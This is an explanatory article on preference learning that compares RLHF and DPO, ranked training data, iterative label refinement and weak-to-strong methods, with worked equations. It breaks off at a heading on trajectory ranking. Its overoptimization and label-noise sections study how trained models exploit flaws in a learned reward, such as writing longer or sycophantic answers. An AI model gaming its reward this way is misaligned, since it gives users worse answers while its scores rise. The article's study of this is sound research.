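# Data-centric preference learning: asking people to rank training data instead of model outputs

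## What people compare, and what their answers change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. For language models, a person usually reads two answers a model wrote to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers gather thousands of these choices, sometimes over a million, and train the model to write more of what people pick. Researchers first tried the idea on simulated robots and Atari games, and it later became a standard stage in building chatbots.

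A looser family of methods asks people to compare training data instead of model outputs. A person might compare two recorded robot runs, two web pages, or a human-written solution and a model's rewrite of it. The answers help the developer decide which examples to keep, replace or weight more heavily, or what reward to train on. Both approaches draw on the same limited human attention and have to work with examples and judgements that are partly wrong.

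### From demonstrations to a trained model

OpenAI developed the version of RLHF that became the template for language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used judgements from forty contractors to turn GPT-3, a general text predictor, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

The contractors first wrote demonstrations, which are examples of the desired behaviour, for about 13,000 prompts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then adjusted the pretrained model's weights to make each demonstrated answer more probable. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstrated answer $y$, the loss is $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, called the "policy", assigns to that answer. This loss doesn't distinguish good demonstrations from bad ones, so the model moves toward whatever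 the contractor wrote.

The contractors then ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. The answers came from OpenAI's own models, mostly the SFT models. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert says the main reason for asking people to compare answers is that they find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. He adds that the "chosen" answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong.

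To turn choices into a training signal, developers assume a rule for how people choose. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a hidden score $r$ and sets the chance of preferring one answer to another at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that a person prefers one answer to another is a logistic function of the gap between the two answers' scores. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no preference, as Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*. Two dreadful answers can therefore produce the same data as two excellent ones. The rule also assumes that people choose this way, which may be false. *How Humans Help LLMs*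 (2025) describes it as an idealised setting that most developers adopt, often without noticing.

A reward model is a model that learns these scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For a comparison in which the person chose $y_w$ over $y_l$, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is about 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer 1 point below. In the second case, training pushes the scores toward the opposite order.

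In the last step the SFT model answers fresh prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \;\; \mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from that of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily each unit of divergence is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and because the trained model can otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring replies.

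The result was striking at the time. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Developers can repeat the comparison and reinforcement steps as the model changes. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's annotators made over 1 million comparisons, working in weekly batches because each improved model wrote different answers from the last. Data sampled from the model in training, or from a recent version of it, is called on-policy data. Repeatedly collecting it is one of the larger running costs of output comparison.

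### DPO: the same comparisons without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to drop the separate reward model. They start from a known result, that the policy which maximises the penalised objective has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Take the starting model's probability for each answer, scale it up or down according to the answer's score, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. The trouble is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which is too expensive to estimate in practice. But the equation also works backwards. Solving it for the score gives

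$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Substituting what is left into the reward-model loss yields the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

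The loss trains the model to raise the probability of the chosen answer, relative to the starting model, by more than that of the rejected one. It gives more weight to pairs that the current model orders wrongly. The KL penalty still applies, since $\beta$ and the starting model both appear in the loss.

On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, recalls that it took people until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work, after which it spread quickly. DPO changes nothing for the person making the comparisons, who still sees the same question on the screen.

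### Overoptimization

A learned preference signal only approximates what people want, so training can optimize a model too much for it. In this stage, called overoptimization, the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls.

Measuring it takes some ingenuity, because true quality would require endless human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) got round this with a synthetic set-up in which a "gold" reward model took the place of the human labellers. A proxy reward model learned from the gold model's labels, the policy trained against the proxy, and the experimenters could read both scores throughout. The gold score rose at first and then declined. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the reinforcement-learning curve follows

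$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and of its training data. The formula puts the peak at $\log d = a/b - 1$. If it holds that far out, the whole gain has disappeared by the time $d$ is about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

DPO is also prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score and found that the same formula fitted DPO-type methods well. Correcting for answer length changed the curve but did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse.

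The KL penalty is a weaker safeguard than its place in the objective suggests. It can keep a policy close to the starting model, but in the 2022 reinforcement-learning runs it raised the proxy score at a given distance from that model with no measurable gain in gold score. Better comparisons should help more directly, but how much they help is poorly known. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments varied the number of comparisons but did not produce an explicit law for its effect.

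### Sorting the methods

Everything so far has had people comparing two outputs, with their answers feeding into the model's weights. Either part can change without the other.

| What people compare | The answer changes the model's weights | The answer changes the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Two model outputs | RLHF with a reward model; DPO | Rejection sampling: keep the best-scoring outputs and imitate them |
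| Two existing examples | Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations, then training on it | Ranking texts or images to choose a training set |
| An existing example and a model-written replacement | DPO on pairs that set a human answer against a sampled one | Iterative label refinement (ILR), which swaps demonstrations for model-written ones when comparisons favour the swap |

A judgement in either of the lower two rows is a data comparison: at least one of the items is an existing training example.

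Changing the dataset also changes the weights, because a model then trains on the revised dataset. In the middle column, the preference becomes a score or a gap that training is meant to increase, and increasing it too much is overoptimization. In the right-hand column, the preference determines which examples stay in the dataset, and the model then learns by plain imitation.

Real datasets do not always fit these categories. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) notes that InstructGPT's contractors ranked model outputs, whereas two public preference datasets, OpenAssistant and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), contain preferences between human-written answers. The SHP answers are Reddit replies. A developer who trains a reward model on SHP and then runs reinforcement learning would probably call the process ordinary RLHF, even though people compared existing text rather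 than model outputs.

### Two meanings of "data-centric"

The phrase "data-centric" is ambiguous here. It could describe the methods in the lower rows of the table, where people rank or revise the training data itself. It could also describe work that leaves RLHF as it is and improves its preference dataset by collecting better comparisons, removing bad ones or weighting them.

Published papers mostly use "data-centric" to describe work on preference datasets. Shen and colleagues use it for metrics that help a developer choose between these datasets. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, define data-centric alignment as focusing on the quality and representativeness of feedback data, and contrast it with work on reward models and optimisation algorithms. *A Survey of Multimodal Large Language Model from A Data-centric Perspective*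 (2024) has a section called "Data-Centric Human Preference Alignment" on how teams build preference datasets. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) examines and filters datasets used for DPO.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026) comes closer to ranking training data, since it weights training examples so that the resulting model does well on a chosen target. However, the examples are themselves comparisons, 155,577 of them from users of the Arena website, along with labels that a Gemini model gave to the same pairs. They are used to train a reward model, so the method still repairs a preference dataset.

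Ranking the training data itself seems to have no settled name. "Data-centric RLHF" is not the name of an established method for it, and papers on it are known by the names of their individual techniques.

### Where the noise is

Both approaches exist in a world of faulty data, and the faults enter at different places.

Source data is the large body of text, images or recordings from which a model first learns. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should know about the misconception but shouldn't assert it in half its answers, which is roughly what it would do if it imitated the text faithfully.

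Demonstrations can also be wrong, especially on tasks that the writers find hard. Suppose a fifth of them contain a wrong answer. If the mistakes are random noise, varying by chance from one demonstration to the next, the right answer is still the most common, and a model that gives its most probable answer can do well. If the noise is systematic, with the contractors all making the same mistake on the same kind of question, the model learns that mistake as the answer.

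Shen and colleagues cite agreement rates of 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions, so people disagree on about a quarter of the pairs they compare. *When Data is the Algorithm* checked several DPO datasets against an independent reward model, and in four of them the model ranked the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used software to look for suspect labels and flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, 39% of HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons) and 48% of SHP. It is safer to read these numbers as shares of doubtful pairs than as error rates, since a 48% error rate would make SHP's labels barely better than coin tosses.

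Many pairs with doubtful labels contain no mistake. Yeh and colleagues manually reviewed a sample of Anthropic's comparisons. Among the pairs their annotators disagreed on, they attributed 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion, 29% to different criteria and 28% to subjective questions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes "label noise" from "preference ambiguity" for this reason. One user may like a detailed answer that another finds tiresome, and further checking can't find a correct label for such a pair.

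Label noise also varies from pair to pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models the chance of a correct label as a logistic function of the annotator's ability times the score gap, so even a careful annotator is close to guessing when two answers are nearly equal. *CleanRM* (2026) similarly criticizes classical denoising methods for generally assuming one error rate for every pair. Under the 2024 model, widening the quality gap between answers improves the labels as much as finding better annotators. The same paper also finds that comparing answers to different prompts widens the typical gap under fairly mild conditions. Ranking unrelated training texts may have the same advantage, but only if "better" means the same thing across those texts.

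### Why random errors preserve the order and systematic ones can reverse it

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if answer A's true score is 1 point higher than answer B's, people pick A 73% of the time. The other 27% is ordinary variation in choice, which the fitting procedure accounts for.

Now let 20% of the labels flip at random. The observed rate for A becomes

$$0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.2 \times 0.269 \approx 0.639,$$

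or about 64%. A reward model that fits this rate exactly assigns a gap of $\log(0.639/0.361) \approx 0.57$. A is still ahead, by a little over half the true margin. In general, if a share $\varepsilon$ of labels flips, the distance between the observed preference and 50% shrinks by the factor $1 - 2\varepsilon$. The sign holds until half the labels are wrong.

When a fifth of the labels flip at random, detecting that A is ahead still takes about three times as many comparisons for the same confidence. Large gaps also shrink more than small ones. A true gap of 3 shrinks to about 1.2, and no gap can appear larger than 1.39. The exponential in the formula for $\pi^*$ magnifies the effect on the policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 22,000, while the 0.57 it shrinks to multiplies them by about 300. The model still moves toward A, but less strongly. Shen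 and colleagues saw the same thing in real reward models when they deliberately flipped labels. The predicted preferences drifted toward 50% but mostly stayed on the correct side of it.

Next, keep the overall error rate at 20% and move the errors. Suppose that in a quarter of all pairs the better answer is the shorter one, and that annotators with a weakness for length flip 80% of the labels there and none elsewhere. Every pair has a true gap of 1, as before. On the affected quarter the observed rate for the better answer is

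$$0.2 \times 0.731 + 0.8 \times 0.269 \approx 0.361,$$

and the fitted gap is −0.57. The order has reversed. An audit that reported only the average error rate would give 20% in both cases. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would make the reward model more confident in the wrong order, provided it can tell when the better answer is the short one.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the bias toward long answers among the common errors in preference data, along with a bias toward fluent, confident answers that are wrong. Lambert adds sycophancy and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening words. Policy training searches for whatever scores highest, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that this search amplifies a reward model's errors instead of averaging them out. If the reward model overrates length, the policy will write longer answers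 than any the annotators saw.

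## Using comparisons to correct demonstrations

Faulty comparisons cause most of their harm when training optimizes the model for whatever they reward. One way to avoid this is to use people's comparisons only to choose which examples the model imitates.

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) make the fullest case for correcting demonstrations with comparisons in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*. Their method, iterative label refinement (ILR), uses comparisons to replace poor demonstrations with model-written ones, then retrains the model on the revised set. A "label" here is the answer attached to a prompt in the training data.

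Their argument starts with errors in the demonstrations. People who write code leave bugs in it, and coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot learn to reproduce them. Even ChatGPT training data rated "flawless" turned out to contain flaws. SFT trains these errors into the model before anyone compares two outputs. The comparison stage then has to remove them, which takes a large change in the model's behaviour, and this is dangerous if the comparisons are also unreliable. On this view, it would be better to correct the demonstrations and train a new model that never learns the errors.

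### Models that outdo their teachers

The better examples the plan needs come from the model itself. A strong model trained on a weak teacher's answers often outperforms the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) observed this effect in classification tasks and gave it its name. The weak teacher stands in for people who supervise a system more capable than they are.

Ye and colleagues found the same effect in tasks where the model writes an answer. They trained large models on demonstrations written by smaller ones, and the large models outperformed the smaller ones on every task. This is probably because the large models had already learned much of what they needed in pretraining, and the demonstrations mainly showed them what kind of answer to give.

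The large models still learned some of their teachers' errors. They did much better when trained on correct demonstrations, so the flawed demonstrations had brought out only part of their ability. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes this shortfall mainly to the quality of the weak teacher and to overfitting on its labels.

A model's answers can therefore be better than its training examples on average but worse in many individual cases. ILR relies on an annotator to judge which is better in each case.

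### One round of ILR

Each round starts with a set of prompts and their current answers.

1. Split the set at random into two equal halves.
2. Train one model on each half with ordinary SFT.
3. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it did not see. These answers are the proposals.
4. Show an annotator the current answer and the proposal for the same prompt, and ask which is better.
5. Where the annotator prefers the proposal, put it in the dataset in place of the current answer. Replace at most a share α of all answers in the round. If annotators accept more proposals than that, keep the ones they were most confident about.
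6. Train a new model on the whole revised dataset, starting again from the pretrained base model.

With 1,000 demonstrations and α = 0.15, each of the two models trains on 500 examples, annotators make up to 1,000 comparisons, and at most 150 answers change. The next round starts from the revised set.

The split in the first step guards against memorisation. A model trained on a wrong answer to a question will tend to repeat that answer when given the question again, so its proposal would be no improvement. A model that was not trained on the question is more likely to answer it correctly.

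Restarting each round from the base model matters just as much. ILR carries only the dataset from one round to the next, whereas repeated DPO keeps training the previous round's model and so retains its tendencies.

ILR stays close to ordinary RLHF because the proposal in each comparison is a model output. The annotator sees two answers to one prompt and needs the same skills as in RLHF. After the first round, the model has written some of the "demonstrations", so some comparisons are between two model outputs. These still count as data comparisons because one of the two answers is already in the training set.

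ILR also discards information. DPO learns from both answers in a pair, whereas ILR keeps only the preferred one. If that is the current answer, the comparison doesn't change the dataset.

### The simulated experiments

To test whether a method works with unreliable supervision, an experimenter needs tasks where people make mistakes but someone knows the right answer. This combination is hard to arrange, so Ye and colleagues used small language models in place of fallible people.

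The researchers first trained a small model on correct demonstrations and had it answer new prompts. They used its answers, including the mistakes, as demonstrations for a larger model. They trained a second copy of the small model to be the annotator, using pairs that each contained a correct demonstration and a poorer answer from a half-trained version of the first small model.

The three tasks were GSM8K (school mathematics word problems), BIRD (writing database queries in SQL) and SaferPaca (following ordinary instructions and refusing unsafe ones). The models were Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B (the numbers are billions of parameters). In all four settings a smaller model supervised a larger one, with α at 0.15. GSM8K answers counted as correct if the final number matched, and BIRD queries if they ran and returned the right result. The SaferPaca score was how often GPT-4o judged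 the model's answer better than a reference answer.

Ye and colleagues plotted the score after each round. The plots put SFT, SFT+DPO and SFT+ILR within these approximate ranges:

| Task | Supervisor → trained model | Range covering all three methods | Order at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2B → 7B | 35–38.5% correct | ILR ahead of DPO |
| GSM8K | 7B → 70B | 66–72% correct | ILR ahead of DPO |
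| BIRD | 2B → 70B | 36–44% correct | ILR ahead of DPO |
| SaferPaca | 2B → 7B | 59–67% win rate | ILR ahead of DPO |

DPO added little or nothing to SFT, and in some cases it made the model worse. ILR improved on SFT in every setting, but the margins are modest. The best and worst scores are about 3.5 points apart in the smaller GSM8K setting and no more than about 8 points apart in any other.

On GSM8K, the gains were larger with the 70B model than with the 7B model, which Ye and colleagues take as a hint that ILR will keep working as models improve. This is weak evidence because there are only two settings to compare, and the supervisor also changed from 2B to 7B.

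ILR's confidence filter is one of two features of the set-up that may have favoured it. When annotators accepted too many proposals, ILR kept only the most confident choices, while the standard DPO procedure trained on all its comparisons, including doubtful ones. Some of ILR's lead could therefore come from this filter rather than from editing data.

The other is how the simulated annotator was trained. All the poor answers in its training data came from the small model that wrote the demonstrations, so it may have learned to mark down that model's style. In the first round of ILR, every existing demonstration has that style and every proposal comes from a larger model. An annotator with this bias would favor the proposals, which are better on average anyway. The bias would not help in DPO, where both answers come from the larger model. The experiments do not show how much this mattered,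 but it is a reason to give more weight to the tests with people.

### Why DPO stalled

Ye and colleagues think DPO failed because of both overoptimization and the KL penalty meant to prevent it. When comparisons are unreliable, DPO needs a strong penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, but a model trained on bad demonstrations has to move far from that point.

The formula for the ideal policy, given earlier, shows how this trade-off depends on $\beta$. Suppose SFT has left a model six times as likely to give a certain wrong answer as the right one, and the comparisons correctly put the right answer 1 point ahead. With a weak penalty of $\beta = 0.3$, that point multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 28, making the right answer nearly five times as likely. With a stronger penalty of $\beta = 3$, it multiplies the odds by only about 1.4, so the wrong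 answer remains more than four times as likely.

Suppose the annotators share the mistake, and the learned gap favors the wrong answer by 0.57 points, as in the earlier example about length. With a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.3$), the wrong answer's lead grows from 6:1 to about 40:1, but with a strong penalty ($\beta = 3$) it grows only to about 7:1. A weak penalty therefore lets correct comparisons fix the model's mistakes but also lets wrong comparisons reinforce them, while a strong penalty limits both effects.

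The experiments fit this account. On the smaller GSM8K setting, Ye and colleagues ran four rounds of DPO with three grades of feedback: the small model's comparisons, perfect comparisons from a program that checked whether answers were correct, and an even mixture of the two. With perfect comparisons, weaker penalties consistently worked better. As the feedback got worse, weak penalties began to hurt, and with the small model's comparisons, only a narrow range of strong penalties helped.

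With perfect comparisons, the DPO models that moved furthest from the SFT model improved the most. After a single round, ILR had moved its model much further than DPO had, and the model did not collapse as the DPO model did when the penalty was weak.

ILR can safely make the larger move because a wrong comparison does limited damage. At worst, it adds one bad example to the training set, and SFT trains the model to imitate that example with the rest. The SFT loss doesn't reward the model for going beyond the examples. The DPO loss, however, keeps falling as the model makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, even if the annotator chose wrongly.

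That protection is weaker against systematic errors. If annotators regularly prefer long answers to correct ones, ILR will fill the dataset with long answers over several rounds, and each new model will imitate them. The cap α only slows this process.

Ye and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis. It is a good one because they varied the penalty and the quality of the comparisons separately. But their evidence comes from one task and one pair of models, and they leave open whether RLHF with a separate reward model would fail in the same way.

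### With perfect comparisons, and with none

DPO's poor results might have come from the bad demonstrations, the bad comparisons or both. To separate these causes, Ye and colleagues gave DPO perfect comparisons on GSM8K and ran it on both the SFT model trained on the full, flawed set of demonstrations and a model trained only on the correct demonstrations in that set. DPO improved both models. They conclude that DPO works well and ILR is unnecessary when the demonstrations and comparisons are reliable.

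With flawed demonstrations and perfect comparisons, ILR still gained more from the same number of judgements. The share of correct labels in its dataset rose over the rounds until it approached or passed the accuracy of a model trained on correct demonstrations from the start. This isn't very surprising, because an annotator who never errs never swaps a right answer for a wrong one. The dataset can therefore only improve, and each round is another chance to replace the wrong answers. The share of correct labels is also measured on the training prompts, so a model trained on those labels won't necessarily do as well on new questions.

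At the other extreme, Ye and colleagues tried removing the annotator, since the models already beat their own training data. In each round, they replaced a share α of the demonstrations with new proposals without comparing them. Performance got worse, and even an unreliable annotator gave better results. They suggest that the cause may be model collapse, the decline seen when generative models train on unfiltered model output.

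### People working against the clock

Ye and colleagues then replaced the small models with hired workers. They drew 1,000 instructions from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, and told the workers to spend only one or two minutes writing each answer, so that they would make mistakes on tasks they could otherwise do. One worker, asked to explain "random forest", a machine-learning method, described a forest that does not appear on maps.

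The experimenters trained Llama 3 70B on these answers. Workers then made 1,000 comparisons for each method in each of two rounds, taking 30 seconds to a minute per comparison. ILR used a lower cap than in the simulations, α = 0.1. The experimenters collected the comparisons for DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and reused them to try $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.5 and 1.

GPT-4o judged the resulting models on AlpacaEval, a standard test of instruction following, and the plotted win rates lie roughly between 40% and 50%. ILR improved quickly and finished with the highest win rate. DPO with a weak penalty improved quickly in the first round and then levelled off, while DPO with a strong penalty improved slowly.

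ILR's lead is notable because it used so few of the judgements. With α at 0.1, at most 100 answers could change per round, so no more than a fifth of the dataset changed over the whole study. Workers were at least moderately confident in the model's answer for more than 20% of the questions, so the cap must have excluded many proposals that people clearly preferred.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the results looked most like the simulations with unreliable demonstrations but reliable comparisons. A minute was apparently long enough to recognise a good answer, though too short to write one. The study is therefore good evidence for ILR when people write badly but judge well. It is much weaker evidence about tasks where people also judge badly, which are the tasks that motivated the method.

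The choice of judge raises another doubt, because the judge may favor long answers. The workers' answers were generally shorter than GPT-4's answers to the same kind of instruction. If the model's proposals were also longer than the workers' answers, replacing short human answers with them would lengthen the training data, and a judge that favors length would reward that even if the content had not improved.

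In the second round, workers chose the model's answer less often. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model's answers may have become harder to assess, or may not have improved enough. A simpler explanation is that the first round had already replaced the human answers that workers were most confident about rejecting, so the remaining ones were better on average.

### When "more than half" is not enough

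Ye and colleagues write that the dataset will become more accurate as long as the annotator picks the better answer more than half the time. This is true if the proposals are at least as accurate as the answers they might replace. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, shows what happens when they are less accurate.

Let $a$ be the share of current labels that are right and $b$ the share of proposals that are right, and suppose for now that their errors are independent. A swap changes the dataset's accuracy only if exactly one of the two answers is right. Let $q$ be the chance that the annotator picks the right one in such a pair.

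A wrong label meets a right proposal in a share $(1-a)b$ of pairs, and the annotator makes the helpful swap with probability $q$. A right label meets a wrong proposal in a share $a(1-b)$, and the annotator makes the harmful swap with probability $1-q$. With no cap on replacements, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = q\,(1-a)\,b \;-\; (1-q)\,a\,(1-b).$$

It is positive only if

$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{a\,(1-b)}{(1-a)\,b}.$$

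The left side is the annotator's odds of being right. The right side is the labels' odds of being right divided by the proposals' odds. If the two sets of answers are equally good, the right side is 1, and any annotator accuracy above 50% is enough.

| Labels right ($a$) | Proposals right ($b$) | Annotator must be right more than | Change in accuracy if right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 40% | 46% | +9.1 points |
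| 50% | 50% | 50% | +7.5 points |
| 70% | 50% | 70% | −2.5 points |
| 90% | 70% | 79% | −4.9 points |

The third row shows why an annotator who is usually right can still do harm. Out of 1,000 pairs, 350 have a right label and a wrong proposal, while only 150 have a wrong label and a right proposal. The annotator makes about 98 helpful swaps and about 122 harmful ones.

ILR is therefore best suited to datasets that start out poor, and further gains get harder as the labels improve. If the proposals stayed 40% right and the annotator 65% right, and each round brought new, independent proposals, the gains would stop once about 55% of the labels were correct. In practice the proposals should improve along with the data, which would raise that ceiling, but only as far as the model's ability allows. A developer could estimate these accuracies in advance by having experts check a small sample of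 labels, proposals and comparisons.

The cap α changes the size of the effect more than its direction. If ILR picked at random among the accepted proposals, α would shrink both gains and losses. Picking the choices annotators are most confident in can give better results. In the third row, annotators who are right 80% of the time when they feel sure would improve the dataset if ILR made only those swaps, even though acting on all their choices would damage it.

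Independence is the doubtful assumption. Both half-datasets come from the same demonstrators, so if the demonstrators systematically get a certain kind of question wrong, both models learn the same mistake. Splitting the data protects against memorised errors but not against shared ones. If $c$ is the share of prompts on which the label and the proposal are both right, the condition becomes

$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{a-c}{b-c}.$$

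In the third row, $c$ is 0.35 if the label and the proposal are right independently of each other. If they tend to be right on the same questions and $c$ is 0.45, the annotator has to be right more than 83% of the time. When the proposals are more accurate than the labels, a larger $c$ reduces the accuracy the annotator needs, but it also leaves fewer wrong labels for the swaps to correct.

The annotator may also share the mistake. Someone who wrote a wrong answer because of a misconception will probably still prefer it when a correct answer appears beside it. On those questions $q$ is close to zero, regardless of its average, and the error stays in the dataset.

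This arithmetic implies that replacing a random share α of the labels without any feedback should change accuracy by $\alpha(b-a)$, which is a gain if the proposals are better. But doing so made Ye and colleagues' models worse. The proposals came from models trained on half the data and may have been worse than the labels they replaced. They may also have lost something that accuracy does not measure, such as variety in how they explain a solution.

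### An earlier version of the idea

Engineers were already using models to correct training labels in other settings. *The Re-Label Method For Data-Centric Machine Learning* (Guo, 2023) describes a procedure for industrial tasks such as sorting texts into categories. A model trains on the labelled data and then predicts a label for every example in it. Each disagreement between the prediction and the existing label is treated as a possible mistake, so a person looks at both and decides what the label should be. The next model trains on the corrected data, and the process repeats.

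Requiring an exact match is too strict for tasks where a model writes text. Guo instead measures the distance between the model's sentence and the original, and in practice flags a pair if the two share no words or word fragments. The annotator's job can then be to choose the best sentence, which is almost the same as the task in ILR.

In text classification, reported accuracy on the test data used during development rose from 83.3% to 91.7% after one round and to 93.8% after two. Accuracy as judged by people rose from 88.0% to 97.2% and then 97.5%. In a task of finding names and other key phrases in sentences, the F1 score, which penalizes both missed phrases and false alarms, rose from 73.7% to 88.7%.

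These numbers need some caution because Guo does not compare the method with spending the same effort on new labels. He also credits part of the gain to annotators understanding the labelling rules better with each round, which would help the model even if the predictions they saw had been useless.

Guo sends only the disagreements to a person, which saves effort, and the person may be free to write a new label if both candidates are wrong. In ILR, the person must choose one of the two existing answers. But Guo's model predicts labels for the examples it trained on, so it can miss mistakes it has memorised. His method also relies on people who can determine the correct answer, whereas ILR is meant for people who often can't.

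Like Ye and colleagues, Guo says his method differs from RLHF because it corrects the data used to train the model itself. He considers the two compatible, since judged outputs can be added to the dataset and corrected later.

### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

No independent team appears to have published a replication of ILR. *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* has a similar title but describes a different method, which refines a model's predictions in classification tasks without comparing old and new answers.

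Related work has mostly tried to identify which weak labels to trust without using an annotator. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) trains a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can already answer. It uses the strong model's own answers on those questions and smoothed weak labels on the rest. The method beat its competitors on three benchmarks. In the calculation above, this corresponds to looking for the questions where $b$ is high before replacing any labels.

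*Trust Functions* (2026) removes doubtful labels. It uses the weak teacher's internal activations to predict whether each label is correct, then trains the strong model only on those it predicts are correct. In tests on world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, training on the filtered labels worked as well as training on correct labels, and sometimes better. The predictor must be trained on a related dataset with known correct labels, so the method is harder to apply where nobody can supply them.

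The most ambitious attempt came from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine AI agents search for ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. They scored each method by the performance gap it recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}.$$

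A score of 0 means the strong model is no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as it would if every label were correct. Two human researchers spent a week tuning four known methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days.

One of the agents' methods resembles the first half of ILR. It splits the data in two and trains a model on each part to label the other. It then softens the labels on examples that are hard for the model to learn, whereas ILR would ask an annotator about them. The method recovered 0.62 of the gap, which supports cross-labelling as a way to improve weak labels. However, the task was to choose between two options, and a wrong choice is much easier to correct than a written answer.

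The high scores did not hold in every setting. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics but only 0.47 in coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the label-correction methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. The base model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels, though the team had tried only one simple way of eliciting them.

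Other work suggests that a weak judge's comparisons may be good enough to train on directly. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* finds that a small model's most confident comparisons can train a better model than a full set of human ones. Its method, which gives confident comparisons more weight, used 20% of the human annotations and beat standard DPO trained on all of them. In the simulations, ILR had a confidence filter and standard DPO did not, so the filter may account for some of ILR's lead. Testing both methods with the same filter would show how much of the lead comes from editing the data.

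## Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

ILR uses comparisons to replace bad demonstrations. In an older method from robotics and games, people only rank the demonstrations, which stay unchanged. A reward model learns to reproduce the ranking, and reinforcement learning then trains a new policy to maximize the reward that model predicts. People finish ranking before the policy starts training, and the policy can perform better than any demonstration they ranked.

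Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced the best-known version, trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). A trajectory is the record of one run, such as a robot's attempt to walk or a game of Breakout.

### How a ranking can point past the best run

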